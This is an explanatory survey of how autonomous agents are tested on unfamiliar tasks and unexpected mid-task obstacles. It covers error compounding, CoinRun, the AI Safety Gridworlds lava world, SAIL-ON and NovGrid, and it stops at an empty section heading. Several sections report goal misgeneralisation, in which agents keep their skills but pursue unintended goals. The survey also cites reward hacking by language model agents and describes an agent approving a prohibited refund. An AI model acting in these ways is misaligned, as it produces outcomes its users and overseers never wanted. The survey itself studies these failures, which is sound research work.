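# Testing autonomous agents with out-of-distribution tasks and unexpected obstacles

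## What makes a task or an obstacle out of distribution

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. Examples include a robot arm that moves a bowl onto a plate and a program that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks are in-distribution, meaning that their tasks and conditions resemble those on which developers trained or tuned the agent. A smaller group of tests deliberately changes the tasks or conditions. Some use an unfamiliar kind of task, which is called "out of distribution", a phrase from statistics for data unlike the data a model learned from. Others use a familiar task but introduce an obstacle partway through, such as a tool that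 stops responding, a rule that changes or a file that turns out to be locked.

Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. By itself, the model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools the model calls, feeds the results back and ends the run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a benchmark score measures the model and harness together.

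*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li et al., 2025) compares testing a language model on its own to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. Benchmarks usually measure an agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Both SWE-bench, where agents resolve real issues from software projects, and WebArena, where they carry out tasks on websites, use this measure. The conditions an agent works under get less attention. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) says that the common benchmarks for tool-using agents mostly assume well-formed requests, clearly distinct tools and tools that behave the same way every time.

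### The parts of a task, and what can change

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task as $\tau = (d, S_0, \mathcal{T}, v)$, where $d$ is a description in ordinary language, $S_0$ is the initial state, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $v$ is a check that compares the final state with the initial one and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a flight booking, the check looks up the reservation and confirms that its status is "confirmed" and that it has the right passenger's name. Two agents that call different tools in a different order both pass if they produce the same booking, so a tester can break a tool partway through a run and still score it.

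Each part can shift. A user can word the request differently or mistype it. The observations can degrade, as when a robot's camera blurs. The set of tools can gain a near-duplicate with the wrong parameters. The environment's dynamics, meaning the effects of actions, can change while everything looks the same, as when a call that used to return search results now times out. The goal can also change. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names two of these cases for agents that learn from a numerical reward: "task generalisation" when only the reward differs between training and test, and "dynamics generalisation" when only the dynamics do.

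These changes reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Zhou and colleagues built 22 perturbations (controlled changes that the tester makes), based each on a documented failure or a published study, and ran them on 21 models. Noisy wording lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading text about a tool, such as a false hint about its speed, lowered it by roughly 40%, and errors returned by the tool lowered it by roughly 30%. The models were small by the standards of 2026 (mostly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and the tasks were single requests, so the percentages may well not carry over to a current agent on a long job. The differences are still a good reason to distrust any claim that an agent is "robust to shift" that doesn't specify the shift.

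An older division from statistics groups the items in this list differently. Let $x$ be what the agent sees and $y$ the right response. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but the right response to any given input stays the same, as when a refund request arrives in an unfamiliar dialect. Under concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different response. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes a case that fits concept shift, in which a customer-service agent follows an outdated policy document and approves a refund that the current rules prohibit. Good language skills don't help here, because the customer's message can be ordinary and contain no sign that the previously correct response is now wrong.

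### Why errors compound

An agent can end up out of distribution through its own mistakes, even if the tester does nothing to cause it. A mistake changes what the agent sees next, which may be something its training never covered. This doesn't happen to a program that labels a set of photographs, because mislabeling one doesn't affect which photograph it gets next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the arithmetic for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert visits. Over $T$ steps one might expect about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. The bound is much worse:

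$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the learner's total cost over the run, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The extra factor of $T$ comes from what follows the first error. That error can fall on any of the $T$ steps, and after it the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, with nothing to copy, and may go wrong on every step that remains. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the naive estimate is a tenth of a mistake per run and the bound is ten. This is a worst case, though one that some problems do reach.

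*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no algorithm can avoid the squared growth without further assumptions, since the learner doesn't know what the expert would do in states that it never visited. Ross and colleagues found assumptions that suffice. Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, has the expert label the situations it gets into, adds these to the training data and trains again. The extra cost is then roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the growth is linear. If the mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears. Recovery therefore depends on whether training covered the off-course states and whether the mistake can be undone.

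For language models the usual back-of-envelope version is simpler. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one error sinks the task, then $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to get the length of task at which success falls to a level $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

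At $s = 0.5$, the formula gives about 69 steps for a per-step accuracy of 99% and about 693 for 99.9%. The paper offers it as an illustration. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the paper's own experiment shows that they were not. Models used a supplied dictionary of words and numbers to keep a running sum, one word per turn, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The earlier turns were then rewritten to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, even models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect at that turn when the history contained no errors. The exception was the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before each answer and stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

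That is encouraging for agents that reason this way, but errors in a running sum don't damage an environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's early errors can spread through the state of the environment as well as through its context, and that later actions may not undo them. Even if a model ignores its own wrong answer from ten turns ago, a file it deleted then is still gone.

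### Unfamiliar from the start, or interrupted

An out-of-distribution task is unfamiliar from the first step, such as a game whose controls all work but whose rules are unstated. An unexpected obstacle interrupts, without warning, a task that the agent knows how to do. Some robotics tests separate the two explicitly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, lists static perturbations separately from runtime ones, and changes to the layout of objects appear in both lists. A cup that starts in an odd place and a cup that moves there while the arm is reaching for it may leave the same final scene, but when the cup moves, the robot has to notice that the plan it is already carrying out no longer fits.

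An obstacle can be unexpected in a particular run without being out of distribution. For example, a tester might make a tool time out without warning, but a language model's training data very likely includes thousands of discussions of timeouts and rate limits. An agent that handles the timeout well has shown that it can notice a failure and apply what it has learned. That is useful evidence, but it is only weak evidence of how the agent would handle obstacles that nobody has written about. A test can also put an obstacle into an unfamiliar task, but failures are then hard to interpret unless the tester also tests the obstacle and the unfamiliar task separately.

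### Exact for some agents, a guess for others

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the tester often controls the training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three set-ups: testing in the training environment, in new environments from the same distribution, or in environments from a different distribution. Whoever writes the code that generates the environments knows which set-up applies, so "out of distribution" describes how the experiment was designed.

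It is hard to define a dataset that is truly out of distribution for a language model trained on a huge corpus, but it can be done exactly for a small model. For this reason, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories that should contain essentially no typing errors. It then tested the model on text with typos, which the model had never seen.

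*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "out of distribution" separately for each stage of a large model's training, because each stage has its own data: broad pre-training, then examples of instructions with good responses, then further tuning on preferences. An input $x$ is out of distribution for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if $p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)$ falls below some threshold $\tau_k$. The same input can therefore be in distribution for one stage and out of distribution for another. A coding instruction in an odd format, for example, may resemble many examples from pre-training but none of the instruction examples. A model that failed on it would have the knowledge it needed but fail to follow the instruction. Applying this definition requires a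 representative sample of $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. For models that handle both images and text, *OODBench* (2026) calls the older method of picking categories absent from the training set "empirically unverifiable".

When someone describes a test of a commercial language-model agent as out of distribution, they are generally assuming that it is. The assumption may be very reasonable, for example if the tester invented the task last week. Whether a test is out of distribution also depends on the model, because a later model may have trained on the published test.

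Without the training data, testers can still compare how the agent does on an unchanged version of the task or environment, the reference condition, with how it does on a changed version. In ReliabilityBench, the reference is the original wording with no faults. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs runs more strictly. It tests robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on 40 simulated tasks with five random seeds each, which makes 200 clean runs per model. Each disturbed run has the same task, seed, goal and success check as one of the clean runs, and differs from it by one perturbation at one strength.

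A comparison like this measures how the change affected the agent, but it cannot establish that the change was novel. Performance may drop only because the altered task is harder for everybody. For example, a blurred camera image contains less information, however the agent was trained. The method also suits obstacles better than strange tasks, because a tester can always run the booking without the timeout, but a wholly new kind of puzzle has no unchanged version. For such a puzzle, the tester needs a looser reference, such as familiar tasks of similar difficulty or people's results on the same puzzle.

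| | Ordinary benchmark | Out-of-distribution task | Unexpected obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester samples | Tasks of the kind the developers built the agent for | Tasks of a kind that training left out, or presumably left out | Familiar tasks, each with an unannounced change or failure |
| What stays fixed | Tools, rules and environment | The agent, with no extra training on the new tasks | Starting state, goal and success check |
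| What the score counts | Success rate | Success rate, ideally beside a familiar reference | Success rate with and without the obstacle, sometimes also the agent's response to it |
| What a pass shows | The agent can do such tasks when nothing goes wrong | It can do a task that, as far as anyone knows, it never practised | It can cope with this disturbance at this point in this task |

### Reading a drop

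Two numbers describe how an agent's success rate changes under shift. If $s_0$ is the success rate in the reference condition and $s_1$ the rate under shift, the absolute drop is $s_0 - s_1$, in percentage points, and the retained share is $s_1 / s_0$. In a hypothetical example, agent A succeeds on 90% of the reference tasks and 60% of the shifted ones, and agent B succeeds on 60% and 54%. A drops 30 points and retains 60/90, or about 67%, of its reference success rate. B drops 6 points and retains 54/60, or 90%.

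B is better by both measures of change, and A still completes more tasks under shift. Anyone who had to deploy one of the two under the tested conditions should take A, which wins in both of them. B's figures are informative about something else, namely how little its performance depends on the condition that the tester altered. (Whether an ordinary score predicts a shifted one across many agents is an empirical question, and two agents can't settle it.)

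Among the seven robot models that Chen, Li and colleagues tested, AVA-VLA scored slightly higher than CogACT on clean runs (95.00% against 94.00%) but much lower under perturbation (49.67% against 58.33%). An ordinary benchmark would therefore have put the two in the wrong order for anyone expecting disturbances. The absolute drop in score and the share of the clean score retained can also rank models differently. UniVLA, the weakest of the seven, fell from 79.00% to 39.68%. It lost fewer points than AVA-VLA (39.32 against 45.33) but also kept a smaller share of its clean score (50.23% against 52.29%). A system that starts lower has fewer points to lose, so the absolute drop makes it look more robust than it is.

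An agent that performs badly everywhere can score well on both measures. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model performing at chance on both training and test data has a generalisation gap of zero, since the gap is the difference between its test loss and its training loss. They recommend using the gap to supplement test performance, not replace it. Similarly, an agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks both before and after a change has retained all of its original performance.

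Both measures also compare totals, which can hide changes on individual tasks. If each of agent B's rates came from the same 100 tasks, its 6-point drop could mean that six tasks went from pass to fail, or that twenty did while fourteen others went from fail to pass. Testers can distinguish these cases by pairing the runs of each task, but some of the changes will be due to chance, and only repeated runs of the same task can show how many.

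## Held-out levels and surprises introduced mid-trial in reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2024

In 2018, reinforcement learning researchers still usually tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on. The standard benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, is a collection of Atari games in which an agent repeatedly meets nearly identical situations, so a high score could come from skill or from a memorised route. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh.

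Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep some back for testing. The agent starts at the far left, the only reward is for reaching a coin at the far right, and touching an obstacle kills the agent. The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. The researchers then tested all nine, with no further training, on levels that none of them had seen, and repeated the experiment five times.

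For CoinRun, the generalisation gap is a difference between success rates:

$$G = R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}}$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ is the percentage of training levels that an agent completes, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the percentage of unseen levels that it completes. The table gives some results for two sizes of neural network.

| Training levels | Small network: training / unseen | Gap | Larger network: training / unseen | Gap |
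|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 / 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 / 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 / 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 / 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 / 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 / 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 / 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 / 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 / 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 / 98.29 | −0.18 |

For the small network, each increase in the number of training levels, up to 8,000, lowered the score on those levels and raised the score on new ones. A benchmark that used the agents' own training levels would have ranked them in roughly the reverse of the correct order and missed most of the larger network's advantage. With 500 training levels, the two networks scored 1.3 points apart on those levels and almost 10 points apart on new ones.

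Researchers who train image classifiers have long used techniques that discourage memorisation, such as masking random parts of the picture. Few people used them in reinforcement learning, presumably, as Cobbe and colleagues suggest, because agents were tested on the levels they trained on, which left no gap between training and test performance to close. In CoinRun these techniques narrowed the gap, and adding randomness to the agent's moves during training helped more than any of them.

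Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to 16 games, which they called Procgen. The standard protocol was to train on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps and then test on the generator's full range. To average over games with different scoring, they rescaled each score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

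$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are constants that roughly bound the possible scores in each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and held-out levels.

One Procgen experiment imitated the Atari set-up by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time and letting them advance only when they finished a level. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores showed steady progress. When the researchers tested them on random sequences of levels, scores collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

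Researchers now routinely generate new test cases from seeds, and paired tests such as LIBERO-MOR also rely on seeds. But an unseen CoinRun level comes from the same generator as the training levels, with the same obstacles and the coin in the same place. Under the classification by Kirk and colleagues, it is a new environment from the same distribution, so it isn't strictly out of distribution.

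### Moving the lava

A year before CoinRun, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a small test of the harder case, in which the designers choose how the test environment differs from training. A gridworld is a board of cells, here at most ten by ten, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. In the distributional-shift world, lava lies between the agent and the goal, with a bridge across it. The bridge stays in one position throughout training, and in the test it is one cell away.

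A person would hardly notice the difference, but training on a single map gives an agent no incentive to detect the lava, because a fixed sequence of moves earns the same reward as looking for the bridge and crossing it.

Leike and colleagues ran two well-known learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on a suite of eight such problems. After some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they struggled to reach the maximum return on what the paper classes as robustness problems, including the lava world. In this class, the agent's reward and the testers' score are the same function, so a poor result in the lava world can't come from grading the agent on a rule it had no chance to learn. In the other class, the score depends partly on something the reward leaves out, such as whether the agent pushes a box into a corner.

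*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used small lava grids and reported both the percentage of environments that the agent solved and the percentage in which it reached the lava. A success rate alone would not have separated falling into lava from running out of time, a less serious failure that counted as acceptable. Many later tests of agents that meet an obstacle make a similar distinction between harmless and harmful failures.

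The lava world is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in the gridworlds, and their scores on distributional shift were strongly negative before any training on the task. Reinforcement learning fixed the problem at every model size, including 7 and 14 billion parameters, and validation scores rose along with training scores. After that training, however, the lava world was no longer an unfamiliar task. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the design more systematically, changing one component of a grid task at a time. In one condition, the agent starts from the right-hand side instead of the bottom, while the target and obstacles stay in place. In another, the previously stationary obstacles move one cell at every step.

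### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed one detail of CoinRun to show a failure less obvious than walking into lava. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, more than enough variety by the standards of previous experiments, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to run, jump and dodge enemies reliably. When the coin was somewhere else in the test levels, they still used these skills to reach the end of the level, generally going past the coin.

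Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities out of distribution but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was trained for. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. During training, the intended goal of getting the coin had earned the same rewards as going right, which is probably easier to learn.

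An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than this baseline, so it wasn't completely indifferent to it. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. That figure alone would overstate its success, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. The paper plausibly attributes the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent being better at staying alive, and the agent did run straight past coins.

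A success rate can't distinguish lost skill from a wrongly learned goal. In a hypothetical example, two agents each get the coin in 30% of the altered levels. The first dies or gets stuck in 65% and reaches the end without the coin in 5%. The second dies in 5% and reaches the end without the coin in 65%. The first needs more practice with obstacles, but that practice would only help the second reach the end faster without the coin. The second may also be more dangerous outside a game, because it can use its skills to bring about results that nobody wanted. To tell them apart, a tester has to record where each run ended as well as whether it succeeded.

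Varying the coin's position during training helped the second kind of agent. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random position in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a test level. Training on a hundred thousand levels with the coin in a fixed position had not achieved this. The number of training levels is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do out of distribution unless one also knows which features varied among them.

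The other experiments make it less likely that the result is a quirk of one game. In a maze, agents that had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This isn't clearly an error, since the training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When the testers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

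Determining which wrong goal an agent has learned takes further tests. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate when the agent was just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

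There is also a formal test, which compares two probabilities of the agent's recorded path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is averaged over agents pursuing various possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is averaged over "devices", which have no goal and react to what is in front of them by fixed rules. If the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal. The method worked as intended in a small gridworld. For paths to the wrong goal, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent average and 30 under the device average (lower means more probable). For paths that showed a loss of capability, the figures were 72 and 69. However, the method needs a list of the goals an agent might have, and the computation quickly becomes impractical outside small worlds. Testers of later agents mostly use the simpler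 method of inspecting the final state and the record of the run.

### SAIL-ON: noticing the change and carrying on

The agents in most of these experiments had finished learning when the test began. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted agents that could notice and adjust to changes while working. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined a novel situation as one that violates a stated or unstated assumption about agents, the environment or how they interact. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), an article about one of its projects. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

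The call criticised researchers for usually inventing the novelties they tested their own systems on. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams build novelty generators, each for one domain such as a board game or a video game, and other teams build agents, each of which had to face several domains. A government team checked the results. The agent teams saw a few examples of different types of novelty, but the evaluations used novelties that the generator teams had kept secret. In *OpenMIND*, a presentation about the agent they entered, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues count this blind evaluation among the programme's innovations.

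Monopoly was one of the domains. Each trial was a series of complete games, and the agent kept nothing it had learned in earlier trials. The first games followed the usual rules, which the agent already knew. Then, at a point unknown to the agent, the generator changed something for the rest of the trial, such as the rent on some properties. The agent was supposed to report this novelty as soon as it noticed it and keep playing as well as it could. Some trials contained no novelty, in order to identify agents that always reported one.

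*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes three classes of change in this domain. Class novelties added new kinds of property or new actions. Attribute novelties changed quantities such as rents and mortgage rates. Representation novelties rearranged the board by moving properties or changing their colour sets. The evaluators graded each class as easy, medium or hard and didn't tell the agent's builders which novelties they had used. The programme as a whole later used a longer list, which *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) gives as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

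Detection and performance had separate scores. For detection, a trial counted as correct only if the agent reported a novelty after the change and had raised no false alarm before it:

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{\text{trials with a report after the change and none before}}{\text{trials with a change}}$$

Performance after the change was relative to a baseline agent playing the ordinary game:

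$$\text{novelty reaction performance} = \frac{W_{\text{agent, after}}}{W_{\text{baseline, before}}}$$

where each $W$ is the share of games won. Take an invented set of 100 trials with a change. The agent reports the change correctly in 70, raises a false alarm too early in 15 and notices nothing in 15. Its detection accuracy is 70%. If it wins 45% of its games after the change and the baseline agent won 60% before, its reaction performance is 0.75.

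The second measure is hard to interpret because its denominator comes from a different agent. An excellent player that falls from an 80% win rate to 60% has lost a quarter of its wins, but it still scores an apparently perfect 1.0 against the same baseline. The measure is a reasonable way to check whether the agent is still as good as an ordinary system in an ordinary game. Measuring how well it adapted requires its own win rate before the change, which the evaluators also recorded.

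*NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests in a game of catapults and falling blocks, also measures how quickly an agent detects a change. Its detection delay is the average number of tasks in the changed world up to and including the one where the agent reports the change, so the best possible value is 1. In the programme's military application, described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scored 1 for destroying the target without friendly casualties and 0.5 for failing safely, which meant leaving the target standing but losing nobody and keeping within the time limit. Some recent tests of language-model agents also give partial credit for calling off a task.

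### What the evaluations found, and whose surprises they were

Musliner and colleagues report that OpenMIND's results generally improved between the evaluations at months 12 and 18. The exception was in Science Birds, a clone of the game Angry Birds, where the share of correctly detected trials fell after they removed a detector that had raised alarms more or less at random. False alarms also fell. They concluded that false positives had been raising the agent's detection score because so many of the evaluation's trials contained a novelty.

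The arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that an agent perceives nothing and reports a novelty with probability $q$ in each game, that the change comes after $m$ games and that $n$ more follow. It gets credit for a correct detection with probability

$$(1-q)^m \left[1 - (1-q)^n\right]$$

With $q = 0.05$, $m = 10$ and $n = 30$, the probability is $0.599 \times 0.785$, or about 47%, so an agent that ignores the game correctly "detects" almost half of the novelties. In a trial of 40 games with no change, the same agent raises a false alarm 87% of the time. A detection score therefore means little without the false-alarm rate from unchanged trials. The same applies to any current test that credits an agent for reporting a fault when every run contains one.

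OpenMIND used a conventional planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and adjusted its model of the domain when a plan failed or something unrecognised appeared. Some of its adjustments were very crude. If a block repeatedly failed to break, the agent stopped trying to break it. If an unfamiliar object seemed to be in the way, the agent tried to remove it. If nothing looked unusual but the game wouldn't end, it shot at anything. Musliner and colleagues found that such strategies were effective even though the agent had no explanation of what had changed. They also thought that some random variation in behaviour would get an agent past certain obstacles without its detecting them.

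If a test counts only the score an agent recovers after a change, a good result doesn't show whether the agent worked out the new rule or tried things until one worked. Trial and error usually does little harm in a game, but it could be much less acceptable where an action can't be undone.

Sometimes an agent should report a novelty without changing its behavior. In Polycraft, a game resembling Minecraft, agents break trees into logs, which takes less effort with an axe. But making an axe from scratch takes more effort than the axe can save in one game. An agent should therefore use an axe if it finds one, but if it finds only the recipe, it should report the recipe and carry on as before. Scoring detection separately from performance lets evaluators credit the agent both for reporting the recipe and for not acting on it.

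The novelty of these changes is harder to judge. The individual changes were kept secret, but agent builders knew the list of categories, helped to revise it and had sample novelties to practise on. The OpenMIND presentation labels some of the agent's ready-made hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a new class of object is a useful tool, with the level of the novelty hierarchy that they address. A secret novelty was therefore a new sample from a distribution that the designers had in mind, much like an unseen level in CoinRun.

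DARPA foresaw part of this problem. In the call, it preferred generators that produced unpredictable changes to ones that picked from a long prepared list, and it asked for novelties that neither the agents nor their builders could easily predict. Testing in several domains also made it harder to succeed with tricks that suited one game. These are good defences against an agent prepared for particular changes, but they do little about changes that nobody in the programme thought of. Musliner and colleagues mention one source of such changes, bugs in the simulator, when they ask "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" An agent that correctly noticed a bug before the official novelty arrived would presumably have been marked as raising a false alarm.

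How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Blind evaluation by a separate team is good evidence that an agent can handle new examples of the listed kinds of novelty, and considerably better evidence than the tests DARPA criticized. A claim about open-ended novelty would need evidence that success on the listed kinds carries over to others. One way to get that evidence is to leave a whole category out of both the examples and the list, then test agents on it.

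### Measuring the recovery

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a project that DARPA partly funded, provides tools to measure what happens between a change in the environment and the agent's recovery, most of which detection scores and win rates leave out. It takes an existing family of gridworlds, with doors, keys and lava, and alters the rules after a set number of training episodes. The agent isn't told about the change, but it keeps learning afterward, unlike the agents in Procgen.

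The paper groups changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the solution longer, for example when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut makes it shorter, for example when the door no longer needs a key. A delta changes the steps but not the length, for example when the blue key now opens the door and the yellow one no longer does.

Balloch and colleagues define four measures in words, which one can put into symbols. Let $P(n)$ be the agent's average reward after $n$ steps of learning in the changed world, $P_{\text{rand}}$ the reward of an agent acting at random there, $P_{\infty}$ the level at which the learning agent settles, and $n_1$ the number of steps in its first episode after the change. Then:

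$$\text{resilience} = P(0) - P_{\text{rand}}$$

$$\text{one-shot adaptive performance} = P(n_1)$$

$$\text{asymptotic adaptive performance} = P_{\infty} - P_{\text{rand}}$$

$$\text{adaptive efficiency} = \min\{n : P(n) \geq 0.95\,P_{\infty}\}$$

The 95% threshold comes from Balloch's later version, in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024); the original requires only that the agent converge. Adaptive efficiency is a number of steps, so lower is better, despite the name.

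In an invented example, an agent earns 0.90 in the original world. The keys then change roles, and a random agent earns 0.05 in the changed world.

| Learning since the change | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One episode | 0.25 |
| 50,000 steps | 0.30 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.50 |
| 150,000 steps | 0.70 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.78 |
| 250,000 steps | 0.80, then level |

Resilience is $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$, so the old behaviour is only slightly better than acting at random. One-shot performance is 0.25. Asymptotic performance is $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$. The agent has converged when its reward reaches $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$, and the first measurement above that is at 200,000 steps. None of the four measures alone shows that the agent never regains its original reward of 0.90.

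Balloch's later version defines resilience as the difference between the best reward before the change and the reward immediately after it without adaptation. For the same curve, this gives $0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$. A high value is good under the 2022 definition but bad under this one, so the two works' resilience figures can't be compared directly.

The later version also combines the periods before and after the change in a single score:

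$$\text{Tr-AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\max(r_S) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{i,T}\right)$$

Here, $\max(r_S)$ is the final performance on the original task, and the $r_{i,T}$ are $K$ measurements on the changed task. With the five measurements from 50,000 to 250,000 steps, the average after the change is 0.616 and the score is $(0.90 + 0.616)/2 = 0.758$. An agent whose performance stayed at 0.20 after the change would still score 0.55, because half of the score comes from performance before the change.

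In one demonstration, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent for 500,000 steps with PPO, a standard algorithm, and then switched which key opened the door. The agent's resilience was 0.0531, compared with a random agent that earned nothing. The agent reached 0.22 after one episode and needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at around 0.8. It had no special means of adapting, and the researchers offered its results as a lower bound for others to beat.

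Balloch later compared eleven methods of exploration, meaning ways of making an agent try actions other than the one that currently looks best. Methods that relied on randomness or deliberately sought varied experience were slower to learn the original task but adapted most efficiently to the new one. Judging the methods by how fast they learned the first task would therefore have favoured the wrong ones. However, the efficiency figures include only runs that converged on both tasks, so a method that rarely adapted would look excellent if its few successful runs were quick. Tests of current agents have the same problem whenever they report average steps to recovery only for the runs that recovered.

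Measuring robustness by the drop in score can hide an agent's failure to find a new shortcut. In one experiment, Balloch made the lava safe to walk on, which opened a quicker route to the goal. DreamerV2, an agent that plans with a learned model of its world, never found it. An agent that keeps to the old route has a drop of zero and a retained share of 100%, the same as if it had understood the change and found no advantage in it. *NovelGym* (2024), a later platform for the same kind of test, records how long the agent takes to complete the task before the change and after adapting. Comparing these times can also reveal whether an agent recovered its success rate only by working more slowly.

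Only the beginning of an adaptation curve has a direct counterpart in tests of language-model agents. At that stage, the agent responds to the change with behavior it has already learned and gets perhaps one or two chances. The rest of the curve doesn't carry over because the model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, and a customer whose booking has failed can't wait for 200,000 practice attempts. Recent tests that introduce changes mid-task mostly measure the agent's initial response.

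## Rare road scenes and disturbed robots, 2019 to 2026

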